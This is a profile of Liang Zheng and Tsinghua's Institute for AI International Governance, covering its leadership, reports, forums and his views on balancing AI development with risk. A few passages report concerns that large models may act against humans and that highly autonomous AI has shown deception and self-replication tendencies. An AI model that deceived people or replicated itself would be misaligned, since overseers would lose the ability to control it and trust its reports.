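# Liang Zheng at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance

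## What is the institute, and what post does Liang Zheng hold in it?

The Institute for AI International Governance, or I-AIIG, is a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It studies AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and informal norms through which governments, companies and others steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, has been a vice dean of the institute since it began in 2020.

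I-AIIG has one dean and two vice deans, who rank just below the dean. Some early English notices translate the title as "vice president", including *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS is a separate centre that shares some staff and events with I-AIIG. According to the notice, Liang chaired a session on AI on 16 June 2020 at the World Peace Forum, a security forum that Tsinghua hosts every year. He therefore held the post within about two months of the institute's founding. He still held it in April 2026, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026).

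### Founding and aims

Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020 as a "university-level" body, which means it answers to the university and is not part of a single school or department. In its overview, I-AIIG says it wants to make the university more influential among scholars and policymakers worldwide, and to give China "intellectual support" as the country takes part in governing AI internationally.

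Chinese think tanks often use the phrase "intellectual support," which can mean academic research, advice to officials, or arguments that Chinese delegates might use abroad. I-AIIG set out from the start to help China take part in writing international rules, so in any of these senses it is not a detached observer of Chinese policy. In March 2024, Liang described the institute's work more plainly to the heads of Globethics, an ethics foundation, as AI governance research and policy consultation, according to I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Meets with Globethics President* (2024).

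Much of the institute's public work is bringing people together. It runs the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which first opened in December 2020, along with a lecture series, newsletters and a youth bootcamp on using AI for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Its partners include the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the United Nations Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. In 2026 it became host to a hub of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, for work on ethical and responsible AI. The announcement, *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), describes it as one of the first such hubs in mainland China.

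### How close it stands to government

The institute is part of Tsinghua, a state university, and is not a government office. The Ministry of Education oversees Tsinghua directly, and ministries commission studies from its scholars, appoint them to expert groups and send officials to their conferences. But the institute cannot make rules, and its papers are not binding.

I-AIIG's own arrangements fit that description. Its Chinese website sorts its research into government projects, company projects and research it starts itself. Tsinghua University says that officials from the science, foreign and industry ministries were among the speakers at the opening of the first forum. The foot of I-AIIG's English home page links to the same three ministries, alongside three sister bodies at Tsinghua. These details are evidence that the institute has contact with the ministries and wants to reach them,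 but not that any ministry took its advice.

Liang is also deputy director of one of those sister bodies, the older China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP), whose head also leads I-AIIG. Tsinghua set up CISTP in 2003 with the support of the science ministry. According to Tsinghua School of Public Policy and Management's *China Institute for Science and Technology Policy at Tsinghua University* (2024), its researchers have worked on the state's long-term plans for science and for education, on research for a revision of the law on scientific and technological progress, and on a study of Chinese innovation policy with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The school adds that central and Beijing leaders have commended the centre's recommendations. This is a think tank's account of its own success, so it should be discounted somewhat, but the assignments are specific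 enough to show how such a centre makes itself useful.

### The people who run it

That man is Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. Xue is dean of I-AIIG, director of CISTP and, according to I-AIIG, dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's college. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of the university's School of Public Policy and Management. He also advises the government directly. At a 2026 conference, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) introduced him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance.

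Andrew Yao, who chairs the academic committee, gives the institute its technical standing. He is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, and was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at the time of the 2020 forum.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, gave the institute diplomatic standing in its early years. Tsinghua's notice of the 2020 forum lists her as honorary dean, a title that does not appear on I-AIIG's current leadership page. According to the biographical note to her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she also served as ambassador to the United Kingdom, Australia and the Philippines, chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was the founding chair of CISS.

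Like Fu, the other vice dean, Xiao Qian, has a background in foreign affairs. According to I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*, she worked for the foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings in Russia and the United Kingdom, and joined the staff of the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee in 2015. She came to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped establish CISS and I-AIIG. She is now also deputy director of CISS and head of the university's international office. CISS's *XIAO Qian* names her as one of the main organisers of the institute's forum and lists several rounds of security talks with Americans that she has attended.

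Most of those talks are Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between scholars, former officials and other experts from different countries, held alongside or in place of talks between governments. Because the participants do not speak for their states, they can try out ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an offer. Xiao and Zhu Rongsheng, an expert at CISS, argued in an April 2024 article for China-US Focus that such exchanges between China and the United States can help the two countries avoid security risks and contribute to later international norms for AI. The best-known Chinese example on AI is the dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It began in October 2019, before I-AIIG existed, and has included 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. Because CISS is the Chinese host, the dialogue should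 not be credited to I-AIIG, even though a vice dean of I-AIIG is also deputy director of CISS.

I-AIIG publishes titles for its dean and two vice deans but no job descriptions, so their careers and activities are the only evidence of how they divide the work. Xue, the dean, leads the institute and has the highest state appointments of the three. Xiao, a vice dean, has a background in diplomacy and in organising dialogues. Liang, the other vice dean, has spent his career in policy research, a field he shares with Xue. The vice deans don't strictly divide research and foreign affairs between them, since Liang also chairs sessions and receives foreign visitors.

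### Liang's route to the post

Liang came to AI from the economics of innovation. He entered Nankai University's economics department in 1993 and received his doctorate there in 2003. According to Tsinghua University's *Liang Zheng*, an older biography, he also taught at Nankai's International Business School. He moved to Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management in 2003 for postdoctoral research and began teaching there in 2006. The older biography lists him as an associate professor, and the school now lists him as a full professor. For about fifteen years, Liang worked in a school that Xue was running or helping to run. He is Xue's deputy at both CISTP and I-AIIG. None of the biographies explains why Tsinghua chose Liang as vice dean, but this long working relationship is surely part of the reason.

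Liang's time abroad was mostly in the United States. I-AIIG's official biography, *LIANG Zheng*, lists an executive leadership course at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2010 and a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2012 as a Fulbright scholar, on the US government's academic exchange programme. He spent that year at MIT's Industrial Performance Center, which has ties with CISTP. Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng* adds short visiting posts at Stanford's business school and the East-West Center in 2012, and at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in 2016. It also lists him in a US–China faculty group on business and trade.

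His research in those years covered innovation policy, how companies spread their laboratories across countries, and patents and technical standards. A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. If it includes a patented method, the patent's owner gains power over everyone who follows the standard, so companies and governments compete over who writes it. Much of AI governance raises similar questions about who sets the rules, who has to follow them, and whether a country that arrives late gets a say. Neither the older Tsinghua biography nor Georgetown's lists AI among Liang's subjects. I-AIIG's own version ends the list with "emerging technology and innovation governance". Liang's expertise is in how states manage new technology, and he has no training in computer science on record.

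He had also advised the state long before the institute opened. He took part in the strategic research for the national medium- and long-term science and technology programme, which sets China's science priorities well beyond the usual five years. He worked on consulting projects for the 12th and 13th five-year plans, covering 2011 to 2020. From 2014 to 2017 he was in the expert group for the national innovation survey, which collects statistics on how much innovation happens in China and where. According to the older Tsinghua biography, he also represented China many times at international meetings, including those of the OECD's committee on science and technology policy.

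From 2015 to 2018 he belonged to the expert group of the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue. The two governments held the dialogue with support from experts, so it was closer to official diplomacy than a Track II meeting is.

These appointments are real, and Georgetown's biography repeats several of them, but they are only memberships. The biographies do not record what Liang wrote for any of these bodies or whether a ministry adopted it, and the work concerned science policy in general. They do establish that when he became vice dean, Liang already knew how Chinese ministries take advice and had dealt with American counterparts on a subject where the two governments were often at odds.

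### Liang's other posts, and whose view he gives

Besides being vice dean, Liang has at least two other jobs at Tsinghua, as a professor and as deputy director of CISTP. In a biographical line from March 2024, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management also calls him director of an AI governance research centre. The line appears in *CGTN专访丨梁正:中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), the school's reprint of an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN.

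This is probably the centre described in *Center for AI Governance* (2024), from Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, though that description does not name a director. The centre is based in the school, and Beijing's education commission approved it. It draws on Tsinghua's schools of law, humanities and social sciences as well as its AI institutes. I-AIIG's Chinese leadership page does not list the directorship among Liang's posts, so he may have given it up since. Despite their similar names, the centre and I-AIIG are separate bodies. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) listed them separately among the supporters of a 2023 forum, along with CISTP and CISS.

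Liang holds several posts, but journalists usually introduce him as vice dean of I-AIIG, as CGTN does in its interview with him. In that interview, he argues that regulation helps the AI industry because companies run greater risks when they do not know where the red lines are. He also compares telling a different kind of intelligence what is good for it to advising a monkey. He says that because you cannot talk to the monkey, you put it in a zoo or restrict it in some other way. These are his own informal opinions, and it would be odd to cite them as the institute's policy.

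The same is true of his appearances in *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper. When China's premier announced a plan for international cooperation on AI in September 2025, the paper printed an interview in which the vice dean "shared his views" (China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025)). Tsinghua likewise posted a summary of an earlier *China Daily* article by Liang in the expert opinion section of its website (Tsinghua University's *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025)).

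At other times he does speak for the institute. At the 2024 meeting with Globethics he conveyed I-AIIG's willingness to work with the foundation, an offer only an officer of the institute could make. In August 2026 he represented I-AIIG at a lecture series on AI ethics by laureates of a UNESCO prize. His title is the same on all these occasions, so whether he is speaking for the institute can only be judged by whether he was making an offer or accepting an honour on its behalf, or answering a reporter's question.

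An opinion on I-AIIG's website isn't necessarily the institute's position. The home page carries press remarks by Liang in the same column as an article by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the dangers of an AI arms race.

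## What has the institute published, and what did Liang contribute?

I-AIIG publishes most of its reports under its own name, without listing individual authors. Xue presented the two most prominent, on global governance in 2025 and on national AI capacity in 2026. Liang presented a series of books about AI in particular industries. Presenting a text at a launch doesn't show that the presenter wrote it. The better evidence of Liang's contribution is a report that lists him as a reviewer, the books and articles published under his name, and his talks and interviews.

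### The institute's reports

I-AIIG published the first report in its forum series, the *Tsinghua University International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020 White Paper*, and has since issued a report on every forum from 2021 to 2025. Its *Research Reports* list also includes an April 2021 study of how China used AI against Covid-19. The list gives no author for the white paper or the Covid-19 study.

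Tsinghua University's I-AIIG and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, circulated a mid-2024 report, *Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach*, as a draft for comment. The institute credited Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming of Alibaba and Sheng Shuyang and Wang Jingyu of I-AIIG with writing it, and Xiao and Liang with reviewing it. The Chinese word for the reviewers' role, *shenhe*, means checking and approving. Liang may have rewritten whole pages or only signed off on the draft, but he presumably found its argument acceptable.

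The four authors drew on national policies, industry statistics and company cases to ask what kind of international system would suit a technology still at an early stage. They concede that China trails the United States in senior talent, basic algorithms, models, training data and computing power. They mainly argue that countries are converging on "governing for development", in which rules are meant to help the technology spread safely. They want regulators to be patient, because hype about AI leads people to treat possible risks as existing ones. They also propose an expert body on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. Alibaba sells the models and cloud services that stricter rules would burden, and the draft has a box praising its products, so the call for patience comes partly from an interested party.

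Xue presented *From Consensus to Action* in July 2025, according to I-AIIG's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). The report reviews recent international efforts and finds that governments have moved from theory towards practical steps, but that their consensus is fragile, enforcement is weak and execution is uneven. It recommends rules that regulators can revise quickly as the technology changes ("agile" governance), protected areas of cooperation among the major powers, and networks that include more countries. I-AIIG's announcement doesn't name an author.

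The institute was blunter four months later. In I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), a review of the year's technology and policy, it describes global AI governance as "superficial prosperity but insufficient effectiveness". Summits and declarations multiply, most of them bind nobody, and the gap between what AI can do and what governments can control keeps widening. The institute gives four causes:

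- AI changes faster than rules that need to be stable.
- Policymakers treat development and governance as opposites.
- Competition between states crowds out cooperation.
- Regulators lack tools, including any common yardstick.

The review first recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under real conditions, and standards written while a technology is still in development. It also recommends regular talks between rival states on AI safety and company pledges that outsiders can audit. The last recommendation, which gives the review its title, is a numerical framework for comparing how well countries govern AI. The institute expects such a framework to expose countries with "strong technology, weak regulation" and to draw money towards neglected work such as safety research. The institute does not credit the review to any individual.

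I-AIIG's *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* (2025) came out that same month, again with no author listed on the publication page. The Alibaba draft had already proposed sharing infrastructure by pooling computing power and building open datasets in many languages, so that poorer countries could use AI without each paying to build the same things again.

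According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), Xue presented a consultation draft of the World AI Capacity Index in July 2026. The index uses data from 92 countries and defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It covers six dimensions: knowledge creation, technology diffusion, value generation, strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning. According to the draft, AI development is ahead of governance in many countries, and regulatory institutions and participation in international standards are unevenly spread.

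The index combines development and governance in one model, which fits the institute's view that the two belong together. A country's overall score therefore depends heavily on the weights, but I-AIIG's announcement includes neither the weights nor any rankings. A country with a strong industry and weak regulators could get the same overall score as one with a weak industry and strong regulators, and a reader would have to look at the six separate scores to tell them apart. The index assesses countries, not AI systems, so a high score for regulatory capacity doesn't mean that the models built in a country are safe.

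I-AIIG also features academic research on its home page. One paper reports that automated responders make citizens contact their government less, and that the drop is larger when the AI learns from data than when it follows fixed rules. The home page does not list the paper's authors.

### The application scenarios series

Of the institute's publications, Liang is most clearly linked in public to its books on AI applications. Each describes how organisations in one Chinese industry use AI. The first four, launched in July 2025, cover finance, government services and social governance, education, and vehicles. Xiao hosted the launch. I-AIIG named Tao Haiqing of Zhijiang Intelligence, Liu Lihui of China Development Press and Sun Yutao of Dalian University of Technology as leading the series. Liang introduced the series a year later, when I-AIIG said that volumes on logistics, telecommunications,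 culture and tourism, energy and the creative industries were in development. I-AIIG did not name him as an editor or author in either announcement.

According to I-AIIG's summary, the finance volume covers where banks and other firms apply AI, the technical architecture, the data, the surrounding industry and how to put a system in place. It then presents ten cases. The volume on government services covers the same five topics and presents eleven cases.

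More information is available about the vehicle volume, *Artificial Intelligence plus Automobile*. Dalian University of Technology's *SEM Unveils Artificial Intelligence plus Automobile at 2025 WAIC* (2025) names Sun as editor, with Dong Jiuyu and Wang Gongtai, from the same school of economics and management, as associate editors. The book is about intelligent connected vehicles, which exchange data with their surroundings and leave some or all of the driving to software. It covers typical uses, technology, data and parts suppliers, includes nine cases, and ends with policy recommendations. I-AIIG says the book should help government, companies and researchers find practical directions and speed up real-world use. The Dalian school hopes it will help China's industry "seize the initiative in global competition".

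That makes the book at least as much about industrial strategy as about regulation. Chinese policymakers also use the word "scenario" in both areas. The Alibaba draft describes a 2022 programme in which the science ministry and five other bodies set out to build nearly a thousand "application scenarios", meaning places to use AI. Liang recommends scenario-based governance, in which officials write separate rules for each scenario, such as driving, finance or medicine, instead of one set of rules for all AI.

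A book of cases could inform both jobs, though perhaps not equally well. The Dalian school says its nine cases show "innovative achievements", which is what a company looking for ideas wants. A regulator would learn more from a system that failed, or one that a bank or carmaker tried and gave up.

### What Liang has signed

The bibliography of the Alibaba draft lists seven works from 2022 and 2023 that Liang wrote or co-wrote. He is listed as the sole author of two of the books, *Agility and Coordination* and a volume whose title means roughly *Conversations on AI Governance*. He wrote *AI Governance Framework and Implementation Path* with Xue, Zhang Hui and Zeng Xiong, and a book on AI ethics, *Black Mirror and Order*, with Liu Zhiyi and Zheng Yejie.

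The other three are journal articles. Liang wrote one with Pang Zhenjing and Xue on the ideas behind AI governance, and one with He Jiang on the uses of ChatGPT and the difficulty of governing it. The third, published with Zhang Hui in 2022, is about building a "balanced and inclusive" governance system, so he was already writing about balance before the global rush into chatbots. These works are much stronger evidence of his thinking than a launch notice, and they show that he and Xue wrote about AI together as well as running an institute.

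Policy briefs, short papers in which scholars advise decision-makers, are harder to trace. I-AIIG's website sorts its publications into annual reports, research reports, books and papers, with no heading for briefs. Chinese scholars write many briefs for officials only, so Liang may have written some that are not public.

### What Liang argues

Liang (2025) wrote in *China shaping AI governance mechanism* that AI models are becoming more autonomous and that existing governance structures can no longer keep up. He repeats the point in remarks on I-AIIG's home page, adding that the gaps in capability between countries are widening and that consensus is hard to build.

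In the 2025 article, he argues that the international response is weak because Western countries form "exclusive circles", many poorer countries lack infrastructure, technical resources and trained people, and competition between states to write the standards fragments the system. He proposes an open dialogue within the UN framework, in which poorer countries would have a fair part. In *Expert*, a short CGTN item from October 2025, he praises China's Global Governance Initiative in similar terms, as a route to a system "not about winners or losers".

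He criticises Western governments in the article and has only praise for China's approach, which is normal for an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper but limits its value as analysis. The institute's review of 2025 is more useful on the UN. I-AIIG welcomes the UN's new dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel there, but points out that both are largely advisory, depend on voluntary cooperation and cannot enforce anything. In his article, Liang bases his case for putting the UN at the centre on who is represented, and does not explain how the UN would make a powerful state comply.

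Liang's best-known position is that "AI governance requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention," as he told an online conference in April 2026, according to I-AIIG. "Dynamic" presumably means that the right mix changes as the technology does. He described China's system as increasingly institutionalised and scenario-based, and as including data security, algorithm regulation and ethical standards. Behind his position is a claim about the harm of going without AI. In the 2025 article, Liang presents it as China's position that failure to develop "constitutes the greatest insecurity", and the Alibaba draft that he reviewed ends with almost the same point. The claim has substance for a country short of doctors and teachers, where slow adoption also harms people.

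He applies the same reasoning to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify. In September 2025 he told China Daily that advanced generative models "should remain a shared resource". At the April 2026 conference he said that open source can spread innovation more widely but requires stronger governance capacities. I-AIIG's notice does not specify which capacities. The details matter because a developer cannot recall copies of a released model, so a regulator that wants to prevent misuse must either act before release or pursue individual users. In its review of 2025, the institute says that the spread of open models has significantly increased the risk of misuse.

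### Self-driving cars, and what scenario rules miss

Self-driving cars are close to an ideal case for scenario-based governance. The main harm, a car hitting someone, is easy to name, and a transport authority can restrict where the cars run, ask for test results before allowing them on public roads, and decide in advance who pays after a crash. The Alibaba draft cites Chinese trial rules for road tests and a further set that also covers demonstration use. I-AIIG reported that in July 2026 the International AI Governance Association and a Chinese vehicle-testing company launched a scheme to rate the AI in a car's driving, cockpit, control and cloud systems.

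Narrow rules like these also give governments something concrete to negotiate. Regulators who disagree about AI in general may still agree on how a car should brake. In April 2026, Liang said that China and Europe complement each other in autonomous driving and healthcare, and called for more dialogue on standards.

Even self-driving cars still raise hard questions. In its 2025 review, I-AIIG asks how anyone can guarantee that they will behave safely on streets where unexpected things happen, and how to assign responsibility when a machine acts. But because these questions are about cars, a transport authority knows that it has to deal with them.

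If the carmaker installs a general-purpose language model as the voice assistant, the authority can check whether the assistant distracts the driver or can interfere with the steering. But the same model can also write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer trained it before anyone thought of putting it in a car. The transport authority has no reason to check whether the model can help a criminal break into a computer network, because that has nothing to do with driving. A model that its developer uses only in-house may never enter a regulated scenario. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, make the borders between scenarios even harder to draw, because one agent can book a trip, move money and change computer code in a single job.

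Besides scenario rules, the Alibaba draft describes China's "horizontal" rules, which apply across industries and mostly cover data and algorithms. It reports that 117 generative models had completed the required filing with regulators by April 2024. To show how detailed the standards are, it cites a test set of at least 4,000 questions with a pass rate of at least 95 per cent. Other rules in force by then required labels on machine-generated images and video. Liang counts data and algorithm rules as part of China's system, so it would be unfair to say he wants to regulate AI only by industry.

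Still, a model could pass a long list of questions and carry every required label while having abilities that nobody tested for. The Alibaba draft notes that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, ended up treating the risks of large models separately, and presents this change as a late softening of the law. The change can equally be read as an admission that sorting by use doesn't work well for a model with no fixed use. Zhu Xufeng, Liang's Tsinghua colleague and dean of the School of Public Policy and Management, has started to address the problem of untested abilities. In July 2026 Zhu launched a framework for agent safety, organised around what agents can do, that covers capability assessment, threat classification and policy responses. I-AIIG does not credit Liang with any part of it.

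### Loss of control, and when to stop

Liang takes the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, at least in some settings. In a March 2024 interview with CGTN, he called the inner workings of large models a "black box" and said that such a system "may act against human beings". He called this an "uncontrollable risk", because scientists cannot yet explain the abilities that emerge in large models. He used the monkey comparison to argue that restrictions on such a system should be compulsory. In his 2025 article, he warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI outpaces regulation. He did not raise the subject in the published excerpts of his *China Daily* interview that September.

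The Alibaba draft presents a milder version of this concern, tracing loss of control to technical defects. Its main worry is large models connected to the physical world, in robots and self-driving cars, where the results could be impossible to foresee or trace. If the cause is a defect, a regulator can hope to find it by testing the product. Liang's worry in the interview goes deeper, since a model whose abilities nobody can explain might pass the test and still act against people later. I-AIIG moved closer to his view in its 2025 review, where it said that highly autonomous AI has shown tendencies towards deception and self-replication, and warned of a technology without effective brakes.

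Calling for "balance" doesn't specify when to stop. To weigh development against risk, a government has to know how much danger it will accept for how much benefit, and what evidence would lead it to halt a training run or block a release. Without such a threshold, it can describe any decision to continue as balanced. The claim that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity makes this problem worse, because it gives heavy weight to the danger of not developing before anyone has measured the danger of developing.

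Liang's remark to CGTN about red lines implies that some things should be off limits, but he did not say in the interview where those lines lie, who would draw them or what would happen to a company that crossed one. The Alibaba draft mentions experts who propose red lines, such as an AI system beginning to deceive people, but says that the type, scope and enforcement of such lines depend on further scientific progress.

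That reply has some merit, since nobody has a reliable test for every kind of deception, and a threshold set for one generation of models may be useless for the next. But it also means waiting for the science while companies build the systems in question. A government could instead set a provisional limit and revise it, which agile governance is supposed to be good at. Liang's own comparison to nuclear arms control supports setting a limit. He asked CGTN why countries that reached arms control agreements during the Cold War could not do the same for threats from AI. Those treaties worked because they set numerical limits, such as how many missile launchers each side could keep, even though the two governments still disagreed about most other things.

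## What does Liang do at the institute's forums and in its foreign exchanges?

At the institute's big public events, Liang mostly chairs. He has said more in smaller settings, such as an online conference with a Barcelona research institute. In 2026 he became one of two coordinators of the United Nations University's hub at Tsinghua. CISS runs the best-known unofficial talks between China and the United States on AI, and his name does not appear in its published accounts of them.

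### The World Peace Forum

On 16 June 2020, Liang chaired a session on AI after the pandemic. CISS and I-AIIG organised it jointly as part of a video conference that Tsinghua held in a year when Covid-19 prevented the usual forum. The session had a strong list of speakers for an institute two months old: Xue; Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale; and Max Tegmark of MIT, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

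Russell made three proposals, according to CISS:

- People should know whether they are talking to a human or a machine.
- Machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people.
- Countries should avoid an AI arms race.

Wallach warned that accidents could follow as people hand more tasks to complex systems. Zhang wanted AI companies to sign agreements with their users that set out what happens if the companies break them. The speakers then took questions on arms control and China-US relations.

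CISS summarised what all five speakers said but reported nothing from Liang, so its summary doesn't show whether he shares Russell's view of autonomous weapons. Liang may not have chosen the speakers, since CISS organises the World Peace Forum and may have chosen them itself. The session does show that the new institute could already reach prominent Western researchers and that its leaders trusted Liang to run a discussion among them. Russell now sits on I-AIIG's academic committee, so at least one of those contacts lasted.

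Liang does not appear in the available accounts of later editions. In July 2025 CISS co-hosted a panel on AI in armed conflict, where Xiao spoke as CISS's deputy director. According to CISS (2025), she warned that AI leaves commanders less time to think, misidentifies targets and makes it hard to say who is responsible. Belgium's ambassador to China, Bruno Angelet, called for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which is close to what Russell had asked for five years earlier.

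CISS also listed another panellist, Zeng Yi, as director of I-AIIG, almost certainly by mistake. Xue was the institute's dean that month, and the state news agency Xinhua (2025), covering the same forum, identified Zeng as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a separate body. Anyone relying on the CISS notice would wrongly credit I-AIIG with Zeng's warning that large language models might evolve beyond human control.

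Tsinghua University's *14th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua* names nobody from the institute, but it covers mainly the opening, so it is unclear whether Liang or a colleague sat on any of the 2026 forum's 21 panels. The forum seems to be more CISS's event than the institute's, and when a vice dean of the institute spoke there in 2025, she used her CISS title.

### The World AI Conference

I-AIIG holds a bigger forum of its own at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the yearly government-backed conference in Shanghai. The institute counts its 2026 forum as the fourth in a row, so the first was in 2023.

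| Year | Subject | Reported audience | Liang's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No programme found | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | Governing frontier AI | Not reported | Not named |
| 2025 | Global development and joint governance | Over 500 on site, nearly 500,000 online | Moderated the forum |
| 2026 | Moving from consensus to action | Over 300 on site, over 150,000 views online | Introduced a book series, moderated a roundtable |

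The 2024 forum was the most concerned with safety. According to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), Andrew Yao discussed existential threats in his keynote and called for urgent work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Xue chaired the keynotes, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor who belonged to the UN's advisory group on AI, chaired the panel. One panellist, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said Chinese scholars have a larger role in AI governance than American scholars, who lack computing power and have few ways to influence policy.

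The organisers also launched a white paper on China's main AI application scenarios, according to Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024). Liang introduced a book series on the same subject two years later, so he could have contributed to the white paper, but neither account mentions him.

Liang moderated the 2025 forum, which met at an Alibaba site on the Shanghai riverside. The guests included a former vice minister of science, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington and a former research chief of Microsoft. Liang was probably more a master of ceremonies than a discussion leader, because other people led several parts of the program. Xue and Xiao handled the report and book launches, Xue also ran a conversation between the former ambassador and the former Microsoft executive, and Xiong Yu of the University of Surrey moderated the roundtable.

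In 2026 he had a narrower and more substantive task, moderating a roundtable on how China can contribute to global AI governance. The panellists were three Tsinghua academics, the head of standardisation at the telecoms company Huawei, and a manager at China Merchants' vehicle-testing business. They discussed AI agents, energy use, safety technology and connected cars.

The panellists know Chinese practice well but were unlikely to criticise it harshly. Huawei co-organised the forum, according to I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), and China Merchants' testing business helped launch the car-rating scheme at the same event. Nobody on the panel came from a foreign organisation, so no regulator from a country such as Kenya or Malaysia could comment on whether Chinese methods would work there.

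Xiao moderated the other roundtable, on international coordination, with officials from UNESCO and UNICEF and several foreign guests. Xue moderated the high-level dialogue, where the speakers included a former president of Mongolia. This programme is the clearest evidence of how the three leaders divide the work, with Xue taking the most senior guests, Xiao the international organisations, and Liang domestic policy and industry. But it covers only one morning, and Liang's foreign meetings do not entirely fit this division.

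I-AIIG called the 2026 forum its "largest and most successful" at WAIC, but by the institute's own figures the 2025 forum was larger, both in person and online. The claim is too doubtful to rely on, though the two notices may count attendance differently, since the 2025 figure is for registrations.

### How much a moderator matters

I-AIIG's notices seldom give enough detail to tell how much influence Liang has as a moderator. A moderator may choose the panel, write the questions and press a speaker who dodges, or may only receive a list of names the night before and keep time.

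The institute sometimes reports what a moderator said. According to its account of the 2026 forum, Xue opened the high-level dialogue by arguing that the problem is no longer whether to govern AI but how to do it in a practical and coordinated way. For Liang's roundtable, the account includes only a list of topics and the participants' collective view that innovation needs to be balanced with safety. Liang shares that view, but it is so common at Chinese AI conferences that the participants may have reached it without his steering.

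Liang's repeated moderating is decent evidence of his standing, because an institute does not put someone in front of ambassadors and UN officials year after year unless it trusts him to represent it. The job also brings contacts that a scholar who only does research will not have. But moderating is weak evidence of intellectual leadership, and a reader can learn more about Liang's views from one keynote than from several panels he moderated.

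### The institute's own yearly forum

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum is older than the WAIC series. The first, on 18–19 December 2020, had 70 guests and more than 200 online participants, with the UN Development Programme as its international partner. The second, a year later, drew people from 20 countries, and I-AIIG reports 3 million views of the livestream. That year's theme was building a "balanced and inclusive" system of AI governance. The institute was therefore already using the phrase before it appeared in Liang and Zhang Hui's 2022 article. Liang may have supplied it, but there is no way to tell.

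The institute began taking the forum to other cities in 2023, when it held the event in Hong Kong with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The 2024 edition was at the National University of Singapore. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, lists the UN Development Programme, UNESCO, UN Women and the International Labour Organization among the forum's supporters. Liang's role at these events is less clear than that of Xue, the most visible of the institute's leaders there. Xue gave welcome remarks in Hong Kong as chair of the academic committee, according to HKUST, and a keynote in Singapore.

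### Partners in Europe

Liang's role is better documented in the institute's dealings with European universities. In the summer of 2023 he went to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) on what the institute called its first visit to an international partner since the pandemic. He presented I-AIIG's work to the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Christoph Lütge, had sat on I-AIIG's academic committee since 2021. Lütge then gathered his researchers to discuss Chinese AI governance and the European Union's AI Act. I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM’s Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also lists Liang as director of the Center for AI Governance, which makes it more likely that he led the centre of that name at Tsinghua's policy school.

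Contact with Munich continued after the visit. Alexander Kriebitz, one of the researchers Liang met, spoke on the WAIC panel a year later. In July 2026 three I-AIIG research fellows went to Munich without Liang, according to I-AIIG (2026). Two of them, Wang Jingyu and Sheng Shuyang, had helped write the report with Alibaba that Liang reviewed. A partnership that junior staff can carry on is more valuable to an institute than one that depends on a vice dean, though the subjects were still general: AI governance, ethics and cooperation.

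Liang gave a keynote at the April 2026 joint academic conference with the Institut Barcelona d'Estudis Internacionals (IBEI) on AI and China's global influence. His remarks on balance, open source and cooperation with Europe are the fullest statement of his views at any of these events. According to I-AIIG, he also talked about how AI changes employment, what skills young people need and how talent moves between countries. The topic of talent movement is close to his earlier research on where companies put their laboratories.

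### Foreign visitors

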